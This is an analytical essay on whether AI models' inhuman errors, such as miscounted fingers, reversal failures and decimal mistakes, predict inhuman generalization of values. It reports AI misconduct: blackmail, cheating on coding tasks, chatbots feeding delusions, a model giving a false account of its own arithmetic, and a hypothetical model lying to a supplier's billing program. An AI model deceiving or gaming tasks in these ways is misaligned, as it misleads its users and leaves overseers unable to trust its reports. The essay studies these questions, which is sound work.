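# Do inhuman error patterns predict inhuman generalization on values and goals?

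## What is the question, and why would mistakes say anything about values?

AI models such as chatbots learn from examples, rather than from written rules for recognising a hand or telling the truth. Developers adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of tunable numbers, until its outputs fit an enormous body of examples, and then rely on it to behave sensibly in cases the examples left out. It mostly does, but models that pass professional exams also make mistakes that would be bizarre coming from a person. Some researchers take these mistakes as a sign that a model will also extend values and goals to new situations in ways no person would. Others attribute them to limits of skill, input or data, and doubt that they have much bearing on values.

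In August 2026, people comparing results in the comments of the newsletter AGI Friday tested several current chatbots on a drawing of a hand with six digits. In fresh sessions with Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Fable each gave the wrong count three times out of three, and Opus gave the right one four times out of four. When the tester asked a model that had miscounted to count systematically, it repeated the wrong number. A second tester got correct counts from Fable 5 at every effort setting, and the mismatch baffled the first tester. In one long conversation, Haiku answered six after the user told it that every count so far had been wrong. Fable, which answered next, went back to five and described the answer of six as "caving".

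Suppose a small firm puts the same model in charge of invoices and tells it to keep costs down. Its developers have trained it to be honest, mostly with examples in which a person asks a question and the model answers. A supplier delivers ten crates but bills for nine, and the supplier's billing program sends an automatic message asking whether the invoice is correct. Nothing like this came up in training. Most people raised to be honest would see that a false "yes" is a lie, even if only a program receives it. The model may have learned a slightly different rule, such as "make no false statement to the person you are talking with", which matches honesty in every training example but would allow a false "yes" to a program. Do the miscounted fingers give any reason to expect the model to answer "yes"?

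Generalization is how a trained system behaves on cases outside its training. Researchers call those cases out of distribution when they differ in kind from the training examples, as the invoice does. A system's error pattern is which cases it gets wrong and how, as distinct from how many. Two pupils who both score 80% on an arithmetic test have different error patterns if one fails every question on fractions and the other makes scattered mistakes. An inhuman error is a mistake that people with comparable skill at the task almost never make. The comparison has to be with people of similar skill because beginners at chess make human mistakes that no grandmaster would consider.

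Miscounted body parts fit that definition fairly well. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with an altered count, such as a rabbit with four ears. People got 98.9% of the ordinary pictures right and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models that take both images and text averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The human figures are majority answers from 25 people per picture, each of whom saw it for a few seconds, so they overstate an individual's accuracy a little, though hardly by the 48 points that separate people from models on the altered pictures.

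The argument depends mostly on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit its training data. In a model, this bias comes from the network's design, the training procedure and whatever the network learned earlier. In people, it comes from evolution, bodies and upbringing. A task is value-laden if its right answer depends on what is good, permitted or wanted, and not only on facts. Deciding what to tell the supplier is value-laden in this sense, unlike counting crates. Inhuman generalization on values means extending trained values or goals to new cases in a way that no ordinary person taught the same lessons would.

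Language models are trained in two stages, and both shape their values. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, much of it written by people arguing, confessing, giving advice and blaming one another. In post-training, developers train it to be an assistant, using examples of good answers and ratings of its own. By that point, the model has already been trained on many thousands of passages about honesty.

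That leaves a gap between knowing a human value and being moved by it. A con artist knows what honesty requires but lies anyway. One way to test whether a model knows a value such as honesty is to ask what it demands in a given case. To test whether the model is moved by the value, we can check whether its answer affects what it does when nobody has asked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this distinction in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that ChatGPT will explain that feeding a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, yet it has fed them anyway. They leave the reason open. The model may have trouble accessing the knowledge six hours into such a conversation, or other aims may drive it. In a companion page, *What about the experimental result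 suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they add that a model could have an excellent concept of goodness and still not pursue it.

A model's concept of a value and the influence of that concept on its behaviour can fail separately. A model might have a warped concept of honesty and follow it faithfully, or have an ordinary concept that barely affects what it does. Khamassi (2024) reported failures of the first kind, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot did not recognise some situations that put human values at risk, and argued that real alignment requires the ability to recognise them. An odd error on a counting task could in principle be evidence of either kind of failure, but it is more naturally read as evidence about the concept.

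### The inference in four steps

Hardly anyone who moves from odd mistakes to odd values writes the argument out in full. Laid out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different rules fit the training examples equally well, and the learner's inductive bias picks one of them.
2. Errors that no person makes show that the model's inductive bias is unlike ours.
3. The same bias picks the rule that the model takes away from training on values.
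4. So the model will extend its values to new cases in inhuman ways.

The first premise is close to a mathematical fact. Suppose a case has ten features, far fewer than a real situation has, and each is either present or absent. There are then 1,024 possible cases, and a rule assigns a verdict of yes or no to each one. If a learner has seen the right verdict on 1,000 of them, 2^24 rules, or nearly 17 million, fit everything in its training but differ on the 24 cases it hasn't seen.

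The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes the most extreme version of this argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. The two rules produce the same behaviour until that date, so no test run beforehand can tell them apart, and the same holds for any other date. Arvan concludes that developers can never establish that a model has learned the rule they wanted.

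The logic is right, but it applies to everyone. A colleague's twenty-year record of honesty is equally consistent with "honest until the big chance comes". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this point in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes the plot seriously without a specific reason. Arvan more or less accepts the parallel, since the article proposes managing AI as societies manage people, with police and incentives. People trust colleagues, even though many rules would fit their record, because they assume that other people learn roughly as they do. Premise 1 supports a specific conclusion about machines only if there is evidence that this assumption fails for them, which premise 2 is supposed to supply.

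### Odd errors as a sign of a different learner

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger, who writes the newsletter *The Real AI*, put the case for premise 2 in a 2026 post on why people should not trust AIs even when they behave in ways that would seem trustworthy in a human. The main exhibit is the adversarial input, a picture or text that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it while people usually see no relevant change. Krueger treats the vulnerability of models to such inputs as a primary piece of evidence that they have "alien concepts". The models respond to features of the data that look incoherent to people or that people cannot perceive at all, and they do so even where they otherwise seem to have grasped the concept. (Whether adversarial images really show this is a dispute of its own.)

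Krueger then turns to trust. People cannot test a lawyer on every possible case, so they infer that somebody who passes the bar exam probably has the knowledge and competence that usually go with passing it. This inference works because the examiners know they are testing a human. Krueger thinks passing is weaker evidence about a model, because traits that go together in people may not go together in a model. Training weakens the evidence further, since developers reward models for giving answers that people approve of, which produces signs of trustworthiness whether or not the model is trustworthy. Krueger told a reader that the post was aimed at people who argue from good behaviour alone that AIs are more trustworthy than humans.

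So Krueger's own conclusion is a fairly modest one about assurance, meaning what observers are entitled to infer from behaviour they have seen. It does not by itself imply that a model's values will be strange. People read the post as support for that larger claim mostly because the word "alien" covers both claims.

Another reader replied that adversarial errors might come from alien concepts or from differences in sensory processing, meaning the way an image reaches the part of the model that does the thinking. The reader compared the sensory case to a person who knows they sometimes hear things that are not there, and so trusts their eyes over their ears. Nobody would conclude that this person has a different idea of what a dog is. A sensory fault is probably fixable and unlikely to lead to bad conduct as models improve, whereas a conceptual mismatch runs deeper and may be intractable.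 Nobody in the thread found research that framed the question this way.

This is a real gap in premise 2. An error depends on the learner's bias, but also on the input, the examples the learner happened to see and its general level of skill, and any of these can produce a strange result. Level of skill is easy to confuse with kind of learner. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", but a model could generalize worse than people while learning in the same way. If models were simply at an earlier stage of human learning, their mistakes should look like those of small children. Mistakes that don't are better evidence of a different way of learning than any raw count of failures.

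Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, describe differences that appear even without an adversary. They write that human mistakes come at the edge of what someone knows and cluster, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. Human mistakes also vary with tiredness and distraction, and tend to come with an admission of ignorance. Language models, in their account, make mistakes evenly across topics and with full confidence, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They caution that even if a model understands what makes a product profitable, business users also need to know that it will not forget what money is.

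They then list model errors that resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a question can drastically change a model's answer, as survey researchers also find with people. Models lean towards familiar names such as "America" when asked about less familiar places, much as people tend to say whatever comes to mind first. Some models lose track of the middle of long documents but remember the beginning and the end. Several of the most effective tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else or calling the request a joke, are ones con men use on people. But models can also be tricked by a dangerous request spelled out in ASCII art, letters drawn with keyboard symbols, which would not fool a person.

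So a language model's errors are a mixture, and anyone who argues from errors to bias has to say which errors they mean. Inhuman errors also aren't necessarily random. In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures gave the usual count for the object, such as four legs for a dog with three. These mistakes are inhuman, but they are so regular that somebody who knows the pattern can predict most of them.

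### From counting to conduct

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the people who rely on it tend to assert in passing. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to stating it. They write that bizarre drives in AI are a "special case" of these systems' inhuman psychology, and they support the broader claim with a list of oddities: conversations between chatbots that decay into gibberish, invented facts, a model that mentioned a holiday with its ex-wife, and another that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. These oddities are unrelated if separate mechanisms produce them, but if one inhuman psychology produces them all, each is a sample of it, and the fingers belong on the list as much as the Minecraft box does.

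Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a shorter version of this argument. He observed that developers tell models not to hallucinate or harm people, yet models hallucinate anyway and do, or potentially do, harm people too (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). He at least identifies a shared cause, that models don't reliably follow instructions. But a model may be unable to tell that it is inventing a citation, while it can usually tell that it is helping with something harmful.

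The post *Broadening the training set for alignment*, which is trying to solve the problem, also uses object recognition as a metaphor for how ethical judgements carry over from training, or fail to. It warns that the analogy is loose because ethical judgement should rest on much richer representations than an object recogniser has. That caution seems right. An object recogniser and a chatbot that weighs a supplier's claims against its owner's both learn from examples and both have some inductive bias, but their biases may differ, and even a single model may not apply the same bias to pixels and to moral reasons.

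Premise 3 faces a further difficulty from the pessimists' own side. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a model which acts smart in training will usually act smart elsewhere, but that a model which acts in line with human values in training need not continue to do so. If that is right, competence and values carry over in different ways. A model could then have excellent competence and terrible values, which is the outcome the paper warns about, but its failures of competence would also be poor evidence about its values. It therefore takes some work to reconcile the pessimistic view with the view that miscounted fingers are a warning about values.

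Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A bias can differ from ours in general and still lead to the human rule on a particular subject. People have written a great deal about honesty and almost nothing about six-fingered hands, so the training examples may leave very little room for bias to affect what a model learns about honesty. But bias could still matter a lot there, because those examples mostly involve people talking to people, while the worrying cases involve software with bank access. The premises are compatible with both possibilities.

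### Different, hard to predict, harmful

The conclusion has three versions, and writers shift between them. The weakest is that models will generalize values differently from people. A stronger version is that they will do so in ways people find hard to predict. The strongest is that the result will be harmful.

A system can differ from humans without being hard to predict. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language, and which people use without hesitation because they know exactly what it will do. Similarly, a model that treated honesty as something it owed only to humans would be different from us but quite predictable once users knew about it.

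Neither of these implies harm. A model might extend honesty more strictly than people do and refuse to tell white lies, which would be inhuman but more annoying than harmful. Harm also doesn't require anything inhuman. Barnett and colleagues review the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien drives, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts, and find all of it recognisably human. They go too far in concluding that the evidence therefore favours human-like drives in general, since a model trained on human text would produce human-looking misconduct under many hypotheses about its drives. But they are right that these examples do not show that the drives are alien, and human-like misbehaviour can still do harm.

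Odd errors best support the middle conclusion, which still has consequences. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that safety may not require human-like motives, but he grants that less human-like ones make it harder to ensure that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Why the step comes so easily

People infer general unreliability from odd errors without any supporting premises, and several groups have studied this. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked respondents on an online survey platform how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each respondent how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The change in the estimate measures how far the respondent generalized from one answer to the other.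 They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. Its answer about a television sitcom, for example, had no effect on what they expected of its arithmetic. To find pairs that did change people's expectations, the team trained a small language model on the early responses and used it to choose later questions. This small model predicted fairly well whether a given pair would change a person's estimate, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A baseline that knew only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. People therefore generalize in structured, predictable ways. By the small model's predictions, they also react more to failure than to success, with an average chance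 of changing their estimate of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. And a failure on an easy question lowers their expectations for hard ones, while a success on an easy question has little effect.

These habits make sense for judging people, but they can mislead us about models. One of the team's examples involves morality. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy. Respondents who saw this became more confident that it could say which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, one who stabs somebody in the heart or one who takes away a son's games for skipping school. The model got that question wrong, though a person who knew Hume's work would have got it right.

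The team then asked what would happen if people used such expectations to decide when to rely on a model. For a user who relies on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best of eight models. For a cautious user who wants 99% confidence, it scored worst because its successes had made people too sure of it, although the scores for that user were all within about 0.013 of each other. The models are old, the expectations in this step came from the trained predictor rather than live users, and every question had a factual answer key. The study does show that people readily generalize from one answer to the model as a whole, but nobody asked them to infer anything about a model's aims.

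Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied odd mistakes more directly, using pairs of failures by a parenting chatbot called Dewey. Parents had rated the two failures in each pair equally useless, but only one was a reasonable misunderstanding. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy gets no help from advice on where to install it or from advice on baby food, but the baby food answer looks much stranger. People's belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the strange failures than after the reasonable ones. When later offered a link to the chatbot or a link to articles, 39% of those who had seen strange failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. The strange failures misled people, because Dewey was in fact highly accurate.

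Dreyfuss and Raux explain this by an assumption people carry over from judging each other, that every agent has a single level of ability and every task a single level of difficulty. Under that assumption, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability overall. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reported that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. The effect has limits. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on either simple or complex diagrams, then let them bid to use it. The two groups' average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance.

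People seem to start from the opposite error when they predict choices and preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked participants to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, and their predictions were closer to what other people chose than to what the model chose. So people assume a human-like mind by default, and an odd mistake breaks that assumption all at once. Krueger's warning about trust fits the default assumption very well. The inference from errors to values could still be sound, because people can reach a true conclusion by a bad habit, but the fact that it feels obvious is very weak evidence for it.

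### How far one mistake should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a size on it. Let E be the discovery of some inhuman error, and compare two hypotheses, that the model's values generalize inhumanly and that they generalize in a human-like way. Then

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | inhuman) / P(E | human-like).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the error is under one hypothesis than under the other. An error that is nearly certain under both has a ratio near 1, however weird it looks.

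Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with inhuman value generalization would miscount six-fingered hands with probability 0.95. Suppose a model with human-like value generalization would do so with probability 0.80, because it would have the same image processing and would have seen the same millions of five-fingered hands. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so someone who began at even odds that a model's value generalization is inhuman should move to about 54% after seeing the mistake. With a ratio of 4, they should move to 80%.

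For the ratio to reach 4 with the first number fixed, the second has to fall from 0.80 to about 0.24. The two camps disagree, or should, about whether the second number is that low. One side has to hold that a model that learned honesty the way a person does would rarely miscount fingers, and the other that it would miscount them about as often as any other model. Neither the strangeness of the error nor the number of people who find it unsettling helps decide which side is right.

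The same invented numbers have a consequence that is easy to overlook. If the error has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, its absence has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20, a ratio of one to four. A model that passed the finger test would bring the believer at even odds down to 20%. So on these assumptions a pass would be much better news than a failure is bad news, provided that nobody had trained the model on six-fingered hands to get it through. (Developers do patch embarrassing failures, and a patched test says nothing either way.)

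How much a set of errors adds to the evidence depends on whether the errors are independent. Ten independent errors with a likelihood ratio of 1.19 each would multiply to about 5.6, enough to move even odds to 85%. But independence is a strong assumption. If all ten come from one habit, such as giving the usual count for a familiar object, then the first error reveals the habit and the other nine are expected under either hypothesis. Those nine each have a ratio of about 1, so the probability stays at 54%. The 77% figure from the altered pictures suggests that something like this is true of counting errors, so hundreds of failures on rabbits, dogs and cars may amount to one observation or a handful.

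Selection also weakens the evidence, because the odd errors that reach the public are the strangest ones people found when they went looking. If a model makes a bizarre mistake once in a thousand answers and users look through 5,000 answers, the chance that they find at least one is over 99%. Doubling the error rate would multiply that chance by only about 1.007. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that somebody found a bizarre answer, but we might learn a good deal from how often such answers occur and in which cases.

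Errors on value-laden tasks would have larger ratios. If a model trained on honesty lied to billing programs but never to people, that would be direct evidence about the rule it had learned, without relying on premise 3. A miscounted hand has a ratio much above 1 only if its cause also affects how the model learns what honesty requires.

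## What causes miscounted fingers, brittle arithmetic and reversal failures?

The odd errors that people cite as evidence about a model's values have several causes. The input format can keep the model from receiving the information it needs. Other errors come from the data, which may contain almost no examples of the unusual case, or from the training objective, the score that training pushes the network to improve. The architecture, the way the network's parts connect, can make a computation impossible. Sometimes the model has the information and could compute the right answer, but its inductive bias leads it to learn a wrong rule instead. Only errors with this last cause directly support conclusions about the model's values.

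### Why image generators drew six fingers

Most of the image generators that became notorious for drawing hands badly are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a huge number of pictures, and the network learns to estimate the noise to remove. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image remains.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that a network that learned to remove noise perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At each step it would estimate which training picture the noisy image had come from and move the image towards that picture. This would make the same estimate more confident at the next step, until the copy was exact. Real generators make new pictures, so their noise removal must be imperfect in a useful way.

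Kamb and Ganguli trace miscounted fingers in generated images to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the network updates each pixel using only the pixels near it. The second is equivariance, which means that it treats a patch the same way wherever the patch lies in the image. Under these constraints, different parts of the image drift towards patches from different training pictures, producing a mosaic. Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect noise remover could produce only those two. One limited to a window of three pixels by three can produce an enormous number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the window centred on it.

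Counts go wrong late in the process. The window is wide while the rough layout forms, but in the last stages it shrinks to less than about five pixels. Regions further apart than that then develop independently, so each may or may not become a limb, and no step counts the limbs. Networks that the two physicists trained on small pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. Their equations, which need no training, predicted these faulty pictures one by one from the same starting noise. Across four sets of images, the typical match between predicted and actual pictures was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best version of the theory, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

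These were small networks and tiny images. Commercial generators add attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence each other. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory with one network of that type, the match fell to 0.77. Locality is therefore probably only part of the explanation for extra fingers in commercial pictures. PetaPixel's *Why AI Image Generators Can't Get Hands Right* (2023) reported two other explanations. A spokesperson for Stability AI, which makes the generator Stable Diffusion, attributed the problem to the data because hands are small in most photographs and less visible than faces. The computer scientist Peter Bentley thought that generators had learned the general idea of a hand but not its three-dimensional shape.

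According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), Kamb got the idea from human embryos, which sometimes develop an extra finger because their cells respond to their neighbours without a blueprint of the whole body. Human illustrators do not add extra fingers by accident, but early AI-generated pictures had them, and to Kamb this looked like the failure of a system similar to the embryo's.

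By late 2026, miscounted fingers have mostly disappeared from the leading image generators. Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* compared Meta Muse, Gemini Nano Banana 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.0, expecting mangled hands, and found the results mostly competent. Some generators still make such errors. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) collected visibly faulty generated pictures, and the faults it kept from Midjourney were most often in hands and limbs. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) reports extra and missing fingers from generators without special training, and a substantial drop in anatomical errors after training on pairs of sound and faulty bodies.

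The old generators had no count of the parts they drew, but some later ones have the opposite problem and can hardly depart from the usual count. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) needed pictures of an Audi with five rings in its logo, but Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four when asked for five.

### Why a model sees five fingers on a six-fingered hand

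Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, make this second kind of error when they read pictures. Vo and colleagues tested five of the leading models of spring 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, such as giving a puma a fifth leg or a flag an extra stripe. They did the same with logos, chess positions and board-game grids, and added optical illusions and grids of shapes in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

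All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers fit the familiar version instead. The optical illusions raised the average accuracy, because they were yes-or-no questions on which the models scored about 51%, roughly chance. The average over the other six subjects was 11.4%, and on animal legs it was 2.1%.

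Those scores are out of date, but later models show the same pattern. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 got 15.1% of altered counts right and gave the familiar answer 84.5% of the time. It was right 85.1% of the time on altered pictures from industry, so the bias toward the familiar answer depends heavily on the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues, whose results point the same way, included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with reasoning switched off.

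*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, October 2026) tested basic counting by showing nine models plain black dots on white. Every model was close to perfect up to about four dots, but beyond that they differed enormously. The largest number that a model could count exactly at least 80% of the time was 3 for Grok 4.20, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 (with a wide margin of error), and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, Sonnet 5 got 96.9% of ordinary pictures right but only 47.5% of altered ones, most of which involved far fewer than 20 parts. The two teams used different settings, but weak counting can hardly be the main reason for a gap that large.

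The models' vision encoders, which turn pixels into numbers, captured the extra leg, but the models did not use that information. Vo and colleagues checked this by applying a probe, a simple classifier, to the encoders' numbers. The probe was right about the legs 95.26% of the time, so the extra leg was not being lost before it reached the part of the model that handles language.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. They replaced some of the model's layers with stand-ins whose units mostly respond to one recognisable thing each, then traced which units influenced which. In their account, the vision encoder heavily weights the general concept of a hand, and later layers amplify it. The units for "hand" then strongly activate those for "five", while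 the units for the digit 6 fall to the same level as those for unrelated numbers. Gemma also has circuits that can count things in a picture, but the signal from "hand" overrides them. The details are tentative because the study covers one small model and people had to use judgement to label and group the units.

Experiments on other models are consistent with the same explanation. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points in Vo and colleagues' tests. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, directed 35% more attention to the relevant parts when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, models also gave the familiar answer more often when parts were removed (64 to 67% of the time)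 than when parts were added (22 to 36%).

Warning the models that some pictures were digitally altered added only 4.3 points, and letting four models reason before answering added only 3.8. A case in *CDH-Bench* (2026) suggests one reason the gains were so small. Given a picture of one normal hand and one with six fingers, a model first stated that each hand had five fingers. It then reasoned about the wording of the question and never rechecked the picture.

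People have a mild version of this. Proofreaders miss errors because they read the word they expect, and people working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96% on Vo and colleagues' pictures. But a person who takes a second look will usually count the fingers, while most models do only slightly better with more time. Plain counting errors are more like human ones. Jia and colleagues compare them with those of young children, who are exact up to about four objects and estimate after that. Young children also skip items in a crowded scene, as the models did when asked to mark each object.

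Of the errors in this section, this one is closest to inductive bias in the narrow sense. The rules "give the usual number for this kind of thing" and "count what is in the picture" produce the same answer for nearly every training picture. A model that can count to 20 could have followed either rule, but it mostly follows the first. This is partly due to the data, since hands in text and photographs overwhelmingly have five fingers. But the same data were compatible with counting, so the error also partly comes from the learner's preference for the first rule.

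### Letters and decimals

In 2024, language models became known for claiming that "strawberry" contains two r's. Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks, or tokens, and replaces each with an identifying number. Depending on the tokenizer and the spacing, "strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry", or a single token. In either case the model receives no letters. To count the r's in the three-token version, it has to have learned from other text that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and then add these up.

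An English speaker who had heard the word but never seen it written would have much the same problem. Fluent readers searching a passage for a certain letter also tend to miss it in very common words such as "of", which they read as whole units. Psychologists call this the missing-letter effect. A model that reasons in writing can avoid its mistake by spelling the word out, with each letter as a separate token, and counting the letters. This changes the input but not the model, so the original mistake was little evidence about how the model learns.

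Language models sometimes claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Tokenizers often keep "11" as one token, which can lead a model to compare 11 with 9. That comparison is right in a lot of text, such as lists of software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. In 2024 the nonprofit research lab Transluce examined Llama 3.1 8B with Monitor, a tool that labels a network's units by what activates them. On the nearly identical question of whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the researchers found active units associated with dates, including September 11, and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When they switched such units off, the model answered correctly. So the model had the rule for decimals, but a rule from another setting had overridden it.

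This error is barely inhuman, if at all, by the definition used here. Schoolchildren commonly judge 4.63 to be larger than 4.8 because 63 is larger than 8, carrying over a rule for whole numbers. The model does something quite similar, although, unlike the children, it gets there through Bible verses. Both the strawberry question and the decimal question are so famous that developers have had ample opportunity to train on them, so a correct answer in late 2026 is weak evidence that anything deeper has changed.

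### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced a simple sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given 36 + 59, the model does not work from right to left and carry. It runs two pathways at once:

- One pathway handles rough size. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrives at a total in the low nineties.
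- The other handles the last digit. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

Neither pathway has the answer alone. If the total is around 92 and it ends in 5, though, it can only be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That is a false account of what it did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic by some route of its own. (People are also quite capable of giving confident and mistaken accounts of their own thinking.)

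Other work has found similar mechanisms. *A Geometric Calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes an addition module that represents numbers as positions on circles of different sizes. To add 6 and 8, the module works out the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in parallel, and gets 0, 4 and 4. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, summarises related work from MIT in which models represent numbers on a helix. A helix suits this because the position around it can give the last digit and the height can give the rough size.

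This method is unlike school arithmetic, but it gives the right answer on ordinary sums, so an inhuman method need not show up in behaviour. When it does, the mistake may look perfectly human. If the pathway for rough size slipped to 83 while the other still gave a final digit of 5, the answer would be 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 1. Someone who saw only the wrong answer could not tell which kind of learner had produced it. This makes it hard to infer a model's inductive bias from its error pattern, or to take reassurance from errors that look like ours.

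### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the right parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they gave it ten attempts at each question and accepted a single correct answer. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked who her son is.

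Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-4 learned from, so the team ran a cleaner test with invented people. They trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. Other facts had the description first and the name second. The results for the largest version of GPT-3 were:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
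|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in reverse, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Using larger models, training on many more sentences, and adding other facts that appeared in both orders did not help. But GPT-3 reversed the sentence almost perfectly when it was included in the prompt. The model could therefore make the inference, but it had not stored the fact in a form it could retrieve in the reverse direction.

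Reversal failures probably come from how language models learn. Pre-training gives a model the beginning of a text and updates its weights to make the next word more probable. When the text reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", the update makes the name lead to the description. A link from the description back to the name would help predict some future text, but it doesn't help predict the current word, so the update doesn't favor it. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" and offer this explanation only as a sketch.

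Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps and can use the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Further training with a new method designed to avoid the one-way effect raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got large improvements by training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. They also explain why more text doesn't solve the problem. A few facts appear often and in every order, but most appear rarely, so many are stated in only one direction even across the whole internet.

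In the 2025 paper *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun argue that reversal failures come partly from the architecture. In their account, the network represents a person differently when reading the name than when predicting it, so it doesn't fully connect the two halves of the fact. They built a different design that learned reversals without doubled data. Also in 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues used models' ability to reason flexibly about text in the prompt. They had a model write out what its training documents implied, including the reversals, and added the results to the training set.

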